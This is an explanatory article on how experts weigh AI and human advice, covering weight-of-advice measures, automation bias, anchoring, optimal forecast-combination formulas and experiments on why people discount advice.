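# How experts use AI estimates: weight on advice, anchoring and overreliance

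## What do researchers measure when someone revises an estimate after advice?

Psychologists use the term "advice taking" for revising a judgment after seeing another judgment on the same question. The advice can come from a colleague, a group or a computer program, and it increasingly comes from AI systems. For example, a pathologist might see a program's estimate of the share of tumour cells in a tissue image, or a forecaster might see a language model's probability for an election result. Either can ignore the number, move part of the way toward it or adopt it. Which response is best depends on how accurate the person and the system are, and researchers have found that some experts use AI estimates too little and others use them too much. To distinguish underuse from overuse, researchers first need to measure how far a person moved toward the advice.

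### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design, which researchers commonly trace to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). One participant, the judge, is responsible for the answer and first gives an unaided estimate, often with a confidence rating. The experimenter then shows the judge advice, which is another estimate of the same quantity, and the judge gives a final estimate, which may repeat the first. The researcher computes how far the judge moved toward the advice and, if the true value is available, whether the movement brought the judge closer to it. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) notes that the advisor may be a person, a group or an algorithm, so the design carries over to AI with little change.

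Researchers usually ask judges to estimate the calories in a food, the date of a historical event or the distance between two cities. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* explains that researchers like such questions because judges can revise a numerical answer by any amount. Judges who must choose between two options can only keep their first answer or switch.

An experiment in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) is typical in most respects. Twenty-seven undergraduates each estimated 60 flight distances between European Union capitals and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, both before and after receiving advice. The five most accurate won cinema vouchers. A computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's own first answer by between 5% and 75%, but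 the students believed it came from an earlier participant who had ranked seventh out of 100. This let the experimenters control how far the advice lay from the first estimate. It also meant that the advice held no information about the real distance beyond what the student had already supplied, which affects what one can conclude from the students' revisions.

### Weight of advice

The standard score is the weight of advice, or WOA:

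WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a physician first puts a patient's risk at 40%, an AI system gives 60%, and the physician settles on 48%, the physician has moved 8 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so WOA is 8/20 = 0.4. A value of 0 means no movement and a value of 1 means full adoption. The final estimate is also a weighted average of the two earlier numbers, with WOA as the weight on the AI's estimate, here 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48.

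The formula doesn't include the true value, so WOA is 0.4 whether the revision made the physician's estimate more accurate or less. If the patient's risk is really 60%, the physician's error fell from 20 points to 12, but if it is really 40%, the error rose from 0 to 8.

WOA is also undefined when the AI's advice equals the expert's first estimate, because the denominator is zero, so researchers drop these cases. When the two numbers are close but unequal, small revisions produce extreme scores. With a first estimate of 40 and advice of 41, an expert who ends on 42 has a WOA of 2, and one who ends on 39 has a WOA of −1. If the advice had been 60, the same final answers would have given 0.1 and −0.05.

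Scores below 0 mean that the judge moved away from the advice, and scores above 1 mean that the judge went past it. According to Schultze and colleagues, fewer than 5% of judgments usually fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Like many others, they set negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, while some researchers exclude such cases. Both methods make the statistics easier, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cautions that either can skew the average toward the middle and hide how strongly people reacted.

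Their own study, in which 28 pathology staff estimated tumour cell percentages without and then with an AI system, used a normalised measure that some AI researchers prefer:

normalised reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. The result always lies between 0 and 1. It equals WOA within the ordinary range but differs from it outside that range, as the following values show for a first estimate of 40 and advice of 60.

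| Final estimate | WOA | WOA after clipping | Normalised reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 30 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the last row, a judge who moves away from the AI's estimate, from 40 down to 30, gets the same 0.25 as a judge who moves a quarter of the way toward it. This problem is worse when time passes between the two estimates. The pathology staff gave their second estimates at least two weeks after their first, and people's estimates of the same tissue image vary from one occasion to the next. The normalised measure counts any such change, in either direction, as reliance on the AI.

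Regression avoids the division. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose fitting one statistical model to all the judgments that predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the advice. The coefficient on the advice then takes the place of WOA. On the pathology data this coefficient was 0.44, while the normalised measure averaged 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that if judge and advisor draw on the same information, their estimates rise and fall together, which makes it hard to separate the influence of one from that of the other. This will often happen when an AI system and an expert look at the same scan.

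Whichever formula is used, an average can hide differences in how individuals respond to advice. Himmelstein (2022) cites an observation by the psychologists Soll and Larrick that WOA scores typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. An average of 0.4 could describe ten experts who each moved 40% of the way to the AI's number, or four who adopted it and six who ignored it. Improving the decisions of these two groups would require quite different approaches.

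Advice can have an effect even when the score is 0. In the flight-distance experiment, the students kept their first answer about 80% of the time when the advice was closest to it, but near advice also produced the largest gains in confidence. The students had used the advice as confirmation, which WOA does not reflect because it measures only changes in the estimate.

### Judgments with a right and a wrong answer

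Many expert judgments end in a choice, such as whether to order a test. The simplest measure for these is the switching rate, the share of disagreements between judge and AI in which the judge switched to the AI's answer. Like WOA, it does not show whether switching helped, so researchers also classify the switches by outcome. A change from a correct first judgment to a wrong one after advice is called a negative consultation, and a change from wrong to correct is called a positive consultation.

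Rosbach and colleagues counted positive consultations, where a wrong estimate became right after the AI's advice, and negative consultations, where a right estimate became wrong. An estimate was right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 judgments made with the AI, the pathology staff switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 were positive consultations and 38 were negative. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as 7%, which is 38 out of 560. But the 560 judgments include those where the AI was right or the pathologist was wrong from the start, so no negative consultation could have occurred. The rate must be higher among the cases where one was possible. However, some of the 38 switches may have had little to do with the AI. A pathologist who wrote 27% in the first round might have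 written 23% two weeks later anyway, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided.

A more careful scheme comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They set aside all the cases in which the judge's first answer and the AI's answer agree, since nobody can tell there whether the judge relied on the AI. This is also why the first answer has to be on record. Without it, a judge who ends up with the AI's correct answer may have followed the advice or may have known the answer all along. For the remaining cases they compute two ratios:

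- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases in which the judge was at first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the judge switched to the right answer. The rest of these cases are underreliance.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases in which the judge was at first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the judge stayed with the right answer. The rest are overreliance.

A perfect judge would score 1 on both ratios. Researchers keep the ratios separate because a judge who follows every piece of advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while one who ignores all advice scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

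Schemmer and colleagues tried the scheme on 200 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and analysed the results from 199. Each decided whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw the AI's verdict and decided again. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Without explanations from the AI, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. This means the crowdworkers switched in about 30% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in about 28% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Because these rates are almost the same, the high self-reliance seems to reflect a general reluctance to switch. The researchers interpret it, too generously it seems, as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the two switching rates were about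 39% and 31%, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad, though the rise in relative AI reliance only just reached statistical significance.

Schemmer and colleagues then add a stricter test, under which reliance is appropriate, in terms of performance, only if the judge and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Neither group of crowdworkers passed it.

### What a high weight of advice does not prove

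"Advice taking" is a neutral term for moving toward the AI's estimate. Researchers in this field often go further and say that the AI biased people. Each term for error, such as "bias", makes an additional claim that needs evidence beyond weight on advice (WOA).

A judge who starts at 40, sees an AI estimate of 60 and ends at 56 has a weight on advice (WOA) of 0.8. Depending on the true value, that score can reflect overreliance, underreliance or neither. Overreliance means following AI advice where one's own judgment, or a better combination of the two, would have been more accurate. If the true value is 45, the judge overrelied, because the error grew from 5 to 11. Underreliance means giving the advice less weight than would have made the final judgment most accurate. If the true value is 62, the judge underrelied, because adopting the AI's estimate outright would have been more accurate.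 If the true value is 56, the judge's final estimate was exactly right.

A single case can mislead researchers about whether someone relied on advice sensibly, even when the correct answer is known. Schemmer and colleagues note that if an AI's errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to follow whichever of the two is more accurate on average. A judge who sensibly follows a more accurate AI every time will still be counted as "overrelying" whenever the AI is wrong and the judge's own first answer was right. A fair assessment therefore requires many judgments and some account of how much weight the advice deserved.

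Automation bias means accepting a wrong machine output or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, so it can occur only when the machine fails. In the second case, there may be no AI estimate to move toward, and without one, weight on advice (WOA) cannot be computed.

Anchoring is the hardest to establish. It occurs when a previously seen number pulls an estimate further than the number's information justifies, and the classic demonstrations used numbers that were plainly irrelevant to the question. *Assimilation to External Cues* (Rebholz, Röseler and Groß) treats anchoring and advice taking as related but separate phenomena, both of which draw estimates toward an outside value. *Time for an update* (Schreiner et al., 2024) notes that researchers can apply the same weighting index to an unrelated anchor, an algorithm's output or scientific evidence. The index will be positive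 in all these cases, although a reasonable person should move toward evidence. To demonstrate anchoring on an AI estimate, a researcher needs either a benchmark for the justified weight or a comparison with a number that carries no information.

In the pathology study, Rosbach and colleagues go beyond their data when they take the positive coefficient on the AI's prediction as confirmation of anchoring bias. They also use normalised reliance as a stand-in for both anchoring and automation bias. But the staff were more accurate with the AI. When they worked without a time limit, their average error was 13.6 percentage points without the AI and 11.7 with it. At least some of their movement toward the AI was therefore good use of information. A supplementary analysis gives better evidence of bias, because the staff still moved toward the AI's predictions, though less, when these were of lower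 quality. Even this doesn't prove bias, because a pathologist who cannot tell which predictions are poor has reason to give all of them some weight.

In the flight-distance experiment, by contrast, the advice was worthless by design, so any weight on it was too much if judged by accuracy. But the students believed it came from a strong performer, so it was reasonable for them to move their estimates toward it. Whether someone used advice well given what they had been told is a separate question from whether the advice improved the answer.

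### Who counts as an expert

Most people in these experiments are not experts. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) examined 143 psychology and management articles published between 2006 and 2020, 82% of which reported laboratory experiments. The typical judge in such an experiment is a university student or lay person who answers within minutes, never meets the advisor and stands to lose at most a small bonus. Studies of managers and chief executives generally ask them to recall how they sought advice. These studies do not record a first and a final estimate, so WOA cannot be calculated from them. The review also excluded applied research on medical, legal and financial advice, fields where many practising experts work.

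An expert here is someone who works professionally in the field the question comes from. The pathology staff qualify because 25 of the 28 were pathologists, and more than half of the staff had over 15 years of experience. A physician who estimates city distances does not qualify, and neither do crowdworkers who judge hotel reviews. Schemmer and colleagues warn that their sample of crowdworkers may limit how far their results generalise.

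Results from students, crowdworkers and professionals need to be reported separately. The right weight for an AI estimate depends on how accurate the judge's own estimate is, so a WOA of 0.5 may be too low for a student who is guessing and too high for a specialist who has examined the patient. Professionals also answer to patients, clients or superiors for the result, while anonymous participants do not. Because the samples differ greatly in size, an average across 28 pathology staff and 199 crowdworkers would mostly reflect the crowdworkers.

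## How much weight does an AI estimate deserve?

The weight an AI estimate deserves depends on how large the AI's errors usually are, how large the expert's are, and how strongly the two tend to err in the same direction. Economists who combine forecasts have a formula for the weight that minimizes the average squared error of the final estimate. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues credit it to Bates and Granger (1969). Researchers can use the formula to judge whether a given weight of advice (WOA) is too low or too high.

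### The best weight for two estimates

Suppose an expert and an AI system estimate the same kind of quantity in many cases, and neither is too high or too low on average. Let h be the standard deviation of the expert's errors, which is roughly the size of a typical error, and let a be the same for the AI. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and close to 1 if they nearly always rise and fall together.

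An expert who moves a share w of the way to the AI's estimate ends up with an error of (1 − w) times their own plus w times the AI's. The variance of this error, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

V(w) = (1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

best w = (h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

If a physician's risk estimates have a typical error of 10 percentage points, an AI's have a typical error of 6, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, then rha is 0.3 × 10 × 6 = 18. The best weight on the AI's estimate is (100 − 18) / (100 + 36 − 36) = 0.82.

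| Weight on the AI | Typical error of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (physician alone) | 10 |
| 0.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.82 | 5.7 |
| 1 (AI alone) | 6 |

A physician with a WOA of 0.4 reduces the typical error from 10 to 7.1, but copying the AI's number would have reduced it to 6. In this example, the physician improves on the AI only with a weight between 0.64 and 1. If the typical errors were reversed, with the physician's at 6 and the AI's at 10, the best weight would be 0.18. A WOA of 0.4 would then be overreliance, and the final error of 6.1 would be slightly worse than the physician's own.

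The correlation matters as much as the accuracy. Keeping the errors at 10 and 6 and changing only r gives the following.

| Error correlation r | Best weight on the AI | Error at the best weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 7.6 |

At r = 0.6, the best weight on the AI's estimate is exactly 1, so the physician's estimate adds nothing, even though it is informative on its own. Claeskens and colleagues show that this happens when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, here 6/10. Above that point, the best weight exceeds 1. If the physician says 40% and the AI says 60%, then at r = 0.8 the best final estimate is 66%. The physician's errors tend to run in the same direction as the AI's but are larger, so a physician's estimate far below the AI's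 suggests that the AI's is too low as well. Few people would think of revising this way, and a researcher who clips WOA at 1 could not detect it if they did.

### Averaging, choosing and weighting

Experts rarely know h, a and r. If an expert has no idea whether they or the AI is more accurate, equal weights are the natural choice, because any other weights would favour one estimate without a reason. Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that a simple average requires no information about precision or dependence, though it treats the forecasts as interchangeable.

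Averaging also reduces the risk of a large error. The average is never further from the truth than the two estimates are on average, and it is closer whenever they fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the expert is 10 points too high and the AI 6 points too low, the average is only 2 points too high. If they are 10 and 6 points too high, the average is 8 points too high, halfway between the two errors. In the experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, people often mistakenly thought that averaging two judges' estimates would do no better than the average judge.

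Weights estimated from past errors often do no better than equal weights. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than 50 years of research and conclude that simple averages are hard to beat. Claeskens and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated weights, which add to the error of the combined forecast. In their simulations, they estimated the weight from 30 past observations. Compared with equal weights, this raised the error variance by 3% to 4% when the two forecasts were equally accurate and lowered it by up to about 15% when one was much more accurate than the other. An expert tracking an AI's accuracy might therefore start from equal weights and change them only once a clear difference appears. Estimating fewer quantities also helps. In the physician's example, ignoring the correlation gives a weight of 0.74 instead of 0.82, and the error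 rises only from 5.7 to 5.8.

The expert can also choose one estimate outright, either their own or the AI's. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared averaging with choosing in a model based on how much the two judges differ in ability, how likely the person is to identify the better one, and how much their information overlaps. Averaging was more accurate in most situations, but choosing was more accurate when the difference in ability was large and easy to see. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, added the option of weighting each estimate by how accurate the person thinks it is, which the person may misjudge. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, as that paper assumes, averaging is more accurate than using the better estimate alone until the worse one has three times the error variance of the better one, or about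 1.7 times its typical error.

The table below applies their equations to typical errors of 10 and 6 with r = 0. The expert overestimates the ratio of the AI's error variance to their own by a factor of three in the second row and underestimates it by the same factor in the third.

| The expert's belief about relative accuracy | Weighting | Averaging | Choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
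| Too favourable to the expert | 5.9 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Too favourable to the AI | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 |

The overconfident expert in the second row believes they are slightly more accurate than the AI. If they choose one estimate, they keep their own, with its error of 10. If they weight the two estimates, they give the AI's a weight of 0.48, which is nearly an average, and lose very little accuracy. Bednarik and Schultze find the same pattern over a wide range of values. Weighting beats averaging unless the difference in ability is small or the expert misjudges it badly. It also beats choosing in almost all cases, except when the expert correctly sees that the AI is better but severely underestimates by how much.

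However, assuming independent errors overstates the benefit of averaging. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.3, the average has an error of 6.6, so an expert who correctly picks the AI, whose error is 6, now does better than one who averages. Wang and colleagues make the same point about forecasting models, which usually share much of their data, so combining them helps little. The same applies to an AI and a physician who read the same scan.

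### Probabilities and shared evidence

A weighted average of two probabilities can be wrong even when both are sound. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of forecasters who all say 60% but rely on different information. Someone with all their information could be much more confident than 60%, but any average of their forecasts is still 60%.

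The rule for this case uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so on a logarithmic scale it adds to them, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) accordingly treats log-odds as units of the strength of evidence. If the expert and the AI start from the same base rate, their log-odds combine as follows:

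combined log-odds = expert's log-odds + AI's log-odds − base-rate log-odds

The subtraction is necessary because both reports already contain the base rate, which would otherwise count twice. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives three conditions for the rule to be correct. Both reports must be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the cases given 80% turn out to be true. Both must start from the same base rate. The evidence must also be independent given the outcome: among patients who have the disease, and likewise among those who don't, the physician's findings must not help predict the AI's.

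Suppose 20% of patients like this one have the disease, and the physician and the AI each estimate 80%. In base-2 log-odds, the base rate (odds of 1 to 4) is −2 and each estimate (4 to 1) is +2, so each estimate reflects 4 units of evidence. The combined log-odds are 2 + 2 − (−2) = 6, or odds of 64 to 1, a probability of 98%.

If the two relied on exactly the same scan, there are only 4 units of evidence, and the right answer is still 80%. If half of each one's evidence came from the scan and the other half from separate sources, the total is −2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 4, or 94%. A physician who adds the log-odds as if all the evidence were separate will put the chance that the patient is healthy at 1 in 65, when it is really 1 in 5 if all the evidence is shared and 1 in 17 if half is.

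Averaging the log-odds gives 80% here. Tammet and colleagues show that this is exactly right when both reports repeat the same evidence. Baron and colleagues likewise see no reason to push a forecast toward 0 or 1 when every forecaster already has all the information. So an expert who sees an AI's probability needs to know what the AI based it on, as well as how accurate the AI usually is.

Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, calculate how much this knowledge is worth in the worst case. They compare a person who combines two forecasts with an ideal observer who has all the evidence and knows how it arose. If the two forecasters' evidence is independent given the underlying state of the world, their log-odds rule has an expected squared error at most 0.0255 higher than the ideal observer's. If the evidence may be related in any way, the figure is 0.25,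 and no rule does better in the worst case than always answering 50%. For example, suppose two people each see one of two tossed coins and have to predict whether the coins match. Each can only say 50%, although together they know the answer. Real experts and AI systems will rarely be in this situation, but the result shows that two probabilities alone are not enough to determine how to combine them.

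### An expert without a track record

The formula for the best weight assumes that h, a and r are known, that neither estimate is systematically off, and that the AI is as reliable on the current case as it was on earlier ones. If the AI in the physician's example reads 5 points too high on every patient and nobody corrects for it, the error at a weight of 0.82 rises from 5.7 to 7.0. If the AI's typical error is 15 instead of 6 for an unusual kind of patient, the best weight for those patients falls to 0.23. A physician who still uses 0.82 for them will have a typical error of about 13, which is worse than ignoring the AI.

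A developer's accuracy figures may give a good idea of a, but they can't provide r, which depends on how the particular expert errs. To estimate r, the expert needs a record of cases with their own unaided estimate, the AI's estimate and the true value. This record becomes less useful when the developer changes the model.

Some researchers suspect that people, including radiologists, are poor at updating on AI predictions. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, describe a difficulty that even a perfectly rational expert would face. They imagine an expert who knows their own accuracy and has compared many of their estimates with the AI's, but doesn't know how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. This position is common. For example, a scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but has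 to run the experiments to check the predictions.

If this expert knew how the AI's estimates relate to the truth, almost any new information in them would be useful. Byun and Wilder show that an expert without that knowledge can still be certain of lowering their expected error by using the AI, under two conditions. The AI's estimates must follow the truth to some minimum degree, and its errors must not be positively correlated with the expert's. The expert can then safely give a small weight to the part of the AI's estimate that could not be predicted from their own. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, and the expert's own estimates are noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation.

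Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which are no longer the company's latest. It was 0.22 for predictions of the effects found in 43 social science survey experiments. The mean squared error was 0.0104 for the human forecasts and 0.0285 for the AI's. With these figures, the formula gives the AI a weight of about 0.2, which reduces the error to about 0.0090. However, calibrating the human forecasts against the results reduced it to 0.0052 on its own, and cautiously adding the AI after that reduced it only to 0.0051. The human forecasts were systematically off, so correcting them mattered far more than finding the right weight. On a set of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.96, but this figure is hard to trust because the human forecasts there had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what a person would get by answering 50% to every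 question.

An expert who cannot estimate the best weight can still judge whether the AI is accurate enough for averaging to help. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging them lowers the expert's error as long as the AI's typical error is less than about 1.5 times the expert's own. If the errors are independent, the limit is about 1.7 times. Showing that an AI is within these limits takes much less evidence than choosing between a weight of 0.6 and one of 0.8.

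## How far do people move toward another person's advice?

People usually move about two-fifths of the way toward another person's estimate. Researchers pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 participants, and found an average weight on advice (WOA) of 0.39. The true average may be a little lower. The pooled results showed signs of publication bias, so some studies with low scores are probably missing from the literature. Researchers also commonly set negative scores to 0, which raises the average.

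Psychologists call it egocentric discounting when people give advice less weight, relative to their own estimate, than its accuracy warrants. The researchers who pooled the results treat 0.5 as the sensible weight, so they count 0.39 as discounting. But 0.5 is the best weight only when judge and adviser are equally accurate.

### What changes the average

The description of the adviser mattered most. Judges moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested a low-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a high-quality adviser, such as an expert. A lay person should usually give an expert's estimate more than half the weight, so people may discount good advisers at least as much as average ones.

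The small gap between 32% and 37% suggests that people treat an unknown adviser almost like a bad one. This may have to do with how reputations form. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that judges quickly formed an opinion of an adviser and that advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

The judges' age, gender and the individualism of their culture had no detectable effect on WOA, although nearly all the judges were adults under 65. It also didn't seem to matter whether the advice was optional or whether it came from one adviser or several, but few studies tested either. WOA differed between judges with and without a financial incentive to be accurate, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how the adviser was described and the type of question.

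The researchers conclude that WOA depended on how accurate the adviser seemed, not on how accurate the adviser actually was. Their evidence that actual accuracy didn't matter is weak, because they could determine it for only 35% of the results and left it out of the analysis that separated the factors. They also did not analyse the judges' expertise, so 0.39 is not a baseline for professionals.

When the adviser's description was neutral, judges moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. Experts often face uncertain questions, so experiments with coins and distances may understate how far they would move.

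### What discounting costs

Yaniv and Kleinberger asked judges to estimate the dates of historical events. The judges gave good advice more weight than poor advice but discounted both. A follow-up, *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), reports similar results and shows how much accuracy the judges gained and lost.

Thirty undergraduates answered 15 questions about events of the last 300 years, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. They then saw each question again, along with their own first answer and an adviser's answer, and gave a final answer. The computer drew the advice at random from 50 answers that other students had given earlier, with a new adviser for each question. The students never saw the correct dates, but they earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

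The average WOA was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students had an average below 0.5. Their first answers were off by 56 years on average and the advisers' by 50, so by the formula in the previous section, the students should have given the advice at least half the weight. Yaniv also used the correct dates to calculate the best weight for each question. These weights averaged 0.44, so the students discounted the advice by this standard too.

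Even so, the advice reduced their average error from 56 to 45 years. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. Yaniv calculated that giving the advice 0.17 more weight on every question would have reduced the error by only about two more years, a difference that was not statistically significant.

People lose more accuracy by discounting advice when they have several advisers. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) reports an experiment in which 34 students estimated the calories in 20 foods, saw five other people's estimates of each and then revised their own. Their average error fell from 91 to 76 calories, but averaging all six estimates would have reduced it to 55. Although the students had six opinions to use, their revised estimates were only about as accurate as the average of two randomly drawn opinions.

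A second group of 33 students saw six other people's estimates but knew the food only by a letter. Their average error was 66 calories, lower than that of the students who knew what the food was. They had no opinion of their own to protect and weighted the six estimates more evenly. They were also less confident, which suggests that they saw their ignorance as a handicap.

Advice can also improve answers to later questions, a benefit that WOA does not measure. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) found in three experiments that judges' first estimates became more accurate after they had received advice on similar questions, particularly if the advice was good. For example, someone who sees that their distance estimates are always lower than the adviser's can start guessing higher.

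### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

Few people move 39% of the way each time, because they often choose one of the two estimates instead of averaging them (Soll and Larrick, 2009). In Yaniv's experiment, 58% of the 450 individual WOA scores were 0.3 or lower, 20% were around 0.5 and 22% were 0.7 or higher. The students who could see the names of the foods kept their first estimate in 52.5% of cases, even though they saw five other opinions.

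In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues used a "dual hurdle" model to analyse more than 100,000 judgments from 49 experiments. The model treats each revision as two steps: the judge first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, and a judge who compromises then decides how far to move. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But responses varied a great deal between studies and between participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

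The two steps can have different causes. Himmelstein, who developed the model, regards the first as a quick decision and the second as a more effortful judgment. Suppose that judges decline advice in 40% of cases, adopt it in 10% and move 58% of the way towards it in the remaining 50%. The average WOA is then 0.39, although judges who compromise give the advice more than half the weight. The average is below half because judges ignore the advice in 40% of cases, so encouraging those who compromise to move further would make little sense.

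### Why people favour their own estimate

In the thesis chapter *Context of advice*, Jaquiery reviews the proposed explanations and finds that none has fully held up against the evidence. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. This fits his finding that the more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half 0.33, as one would expect if people who know more can recall more reasons for their answers.

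*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested this explanation by deceiving people about which estimate was theirs. In the first experiment, 99 online participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each of their answers next to what they believed was another participant's answer, and could revise their own. On one question, the researchers presented the participant's real answer as the other person's and an arbitrary number as the participant's own. About a quarter said afterwards that they had noticed the switch.

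People who missed the swap favoured the number they wrongly believed was theirs over the "advice", which was their real answer. If people favour the estimate they have reasons for, they should have done the opposite. They might have made up reasons on the spot, but in another of the experiments people discounted advice just as much under time pressure, when they had little chance to do so. Still, a quick guess at a country's life expectancy may not rest on many reasons, so the result is weaker evidence about a physician who has examined the patient and can list the findings behind an estimate.

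Another explanation is that people overrate their own ability. If they believe they are more accurate than the adviser, it makes sense to give their own estimate more weight. Soll and Mannes tested this in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) by asking people to rate both their own ability and the adviser's. People did overrate themselves, but they discounted advice even more than their own ratings would justify. They also often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though they had the same feedback on past accuracy in both cases. So people know how to average, and overconfidence explains only part of why they don't do it with their own estimates.

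The first estimate might also act as an anchor that keeps the final one close to it. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Harvey and Harries in which judges combined forecasts from four advisers. One of the forecasts was either the judge's own earlier forecast or someone else's, and the experimenters labelled it correctly or incorrectly. The label "yours" added as much weight to a forecast when it was false as when it was true. An anchor should work through the number itself, so anchoring cannot explain the label's effect. However, judges also gave extra weight to their own forecast when it was labelled as someone else's, so familiarity with a number may play some role.

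Writing down a first estimate is not the cause either. When Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel repeated their calorie experiment without asking for one, the students who knew which food they were judging still did worse than those who didn't, with errors of 76 calories versus 66. The students who knew the food had apparently formed an opinion without being asked.

### When caution is sensible

Trouche and colleagues argue that discounting advice protects people from advisers who are mistaken or have interests of their own. On this view, people discount advice by default and give it more weight when they have reason to trust the adviser or hear a good argument.

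In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery simulated populations of 1,000 agents to test whether such caution could improve accuracy. Each agent made 60 estimates and averaged them with other agents' advice, giving its own estimate a fixed weight. More accurate agents had more offspring, which inherited this weight. With honest and equally accurate advisers, the best weight on one's own estimate is 50%. But if even 0.6% to 0.9% of the advice was badly misleading, agents evolved to put 70% to 80% of the weight on their own estimates, much as people do in experiments. The same happened when advice was about 30% noisier than the agents' own estimates. Agents also evolved to discount advice when everyone was honest and equally able but some expressed more confidence than others for the same evidence.

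These results show that discounting can be useful, but not that people discount for this reason. The simulated agents could not recognise implausible advice or learn which advisers to trust, and people can do both. In a small experiment reported in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery told participants that one adviser would always give the best advice possible and that another might sometimes mislead them. In fact, both generated their advice in the same way. When participants rated advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first adviser and 0.48 if it came from the second. This comparison included only 15 people, but an earlier study with the same design gave the same results.

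Even a weight of 0.67 was probably too low. The participants' first estimates were off by about 19 years and the advice by about 8, so the best weight on the advice was above 0.8 if the errors were unrelated. Trust in the adviser's honesty therefore reduced the discounting but didn't eliminate it. An AI system's estimate may not be meant to mislead, but it can be wrong, and an expert may misread the system's confidence level.

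### Distance, difficulty and price

Yaniv ran two more experiments to see how the weight on advice depends on its distance from the first estimate. In one, 48 students received real estimates that were on average 24, 50 or 94 years from their own. In the other, the computer generated advice for 76 students by adding or subtracting roughly 18, 43 or 72 years. The table shows the average WOA for the more accurate and less accurate halves of each group.

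| Source of the advice | Judges | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's estimates | More accurate | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Other people's estimates | Less accurate | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Computer-generated | More accurate | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computer-generated | Less accurate | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

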